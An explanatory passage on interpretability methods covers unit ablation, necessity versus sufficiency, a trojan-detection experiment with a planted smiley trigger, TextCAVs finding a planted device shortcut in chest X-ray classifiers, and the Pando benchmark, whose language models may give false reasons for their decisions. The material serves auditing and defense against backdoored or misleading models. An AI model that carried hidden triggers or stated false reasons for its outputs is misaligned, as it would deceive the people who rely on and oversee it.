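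A unit can contribute to the network's answer even when removing it has no effect. If the next layer uses whichever of two fork units is more active, and both have activation 4, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the answer. Neither unit is then necessary, though each may be sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the inner mechanisms of networks, lists necessity and sufficiency as separate concepts. A researcher can test sufficiency by taking a photograph with no fork and setting the unit to the activation it has when a fork is present.

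Doubling a unit's activation doesn't work for that test, because an inactive unit stays at zero. This may partly explain why inner units helped so little in the trojan experiment. Casper and colleagues chose the ten units whose doubling most increased the target class on validation photographs. A unit that responds only to the smiley would be inactive on nearly all of those photographs, so doubling it would have no effect and it would not be chosen. Their own explanation is that the network probably recognizes a trigger through several units together, and that many of the ten images showed features unrelated to the trigger.

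Setting a unit to zero can also disturb the network in ways unrelated to the feature. Researchers should therefore repeat the measurement with the unit set to its average activation instead of zero, and again with other equally active units. Removing a whole group of suspect units can still leave part of a fault in place, as it did in the melanoma network.

The same measurement works for a direction. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, use CLIP and a trained linear map to turn a phrase into a direction v in the network's activations. The effect of a small step along it is

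S = ∇y · v

where ∇y is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. In the second-to-last layer the score is a weighted sum, so a step ten times as long has exactly ten times the effect.

Nicolson and colleagues planted a bias in a classifier of chest X-rays by removing every training patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no medical device such as a tube or pacemaker. The classifier learned the shortcut, and its AUC for atelectasis was 0.81 on test images with the same bias but 0.68 on ordinary ones. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by S. Of the top 50 for atelectasis, 44 mentioned a device, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data.

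This is good evidence that the method responds to the fault. The 13 show why the fault-free network was necessary, because a few sentences about tubes at the top of the list would not have been enough to conclude that anything was wrong. The researchers also knew what to count, so the test doesn't show that a doctor who didn't suspect a fault would have noticed it.

### Newer models

All the image networks in these experiments were convolutional, so the results don't show how well the methods would find a planted fault in a vision transformer, in a model that combines images and text, or through the features of a sparse autoencoder. The images that Gu and colleagues decoded from edited vision transformer features would be natural candidates for such a test, since the edits already increase or remove features.

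In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained more than 720 language models to make decisions by known rules. Each model follows a decision tree applied to the fields of its input, and the reasons it gives may be true or false. Methods based on gradients beat baselines that use only the model's inputs and outputs, while the other methods performed poorly. These baselines are hard to beat because an investigator who can run the model on chosen inputs can learn a lot about its decision rule without looking inside.
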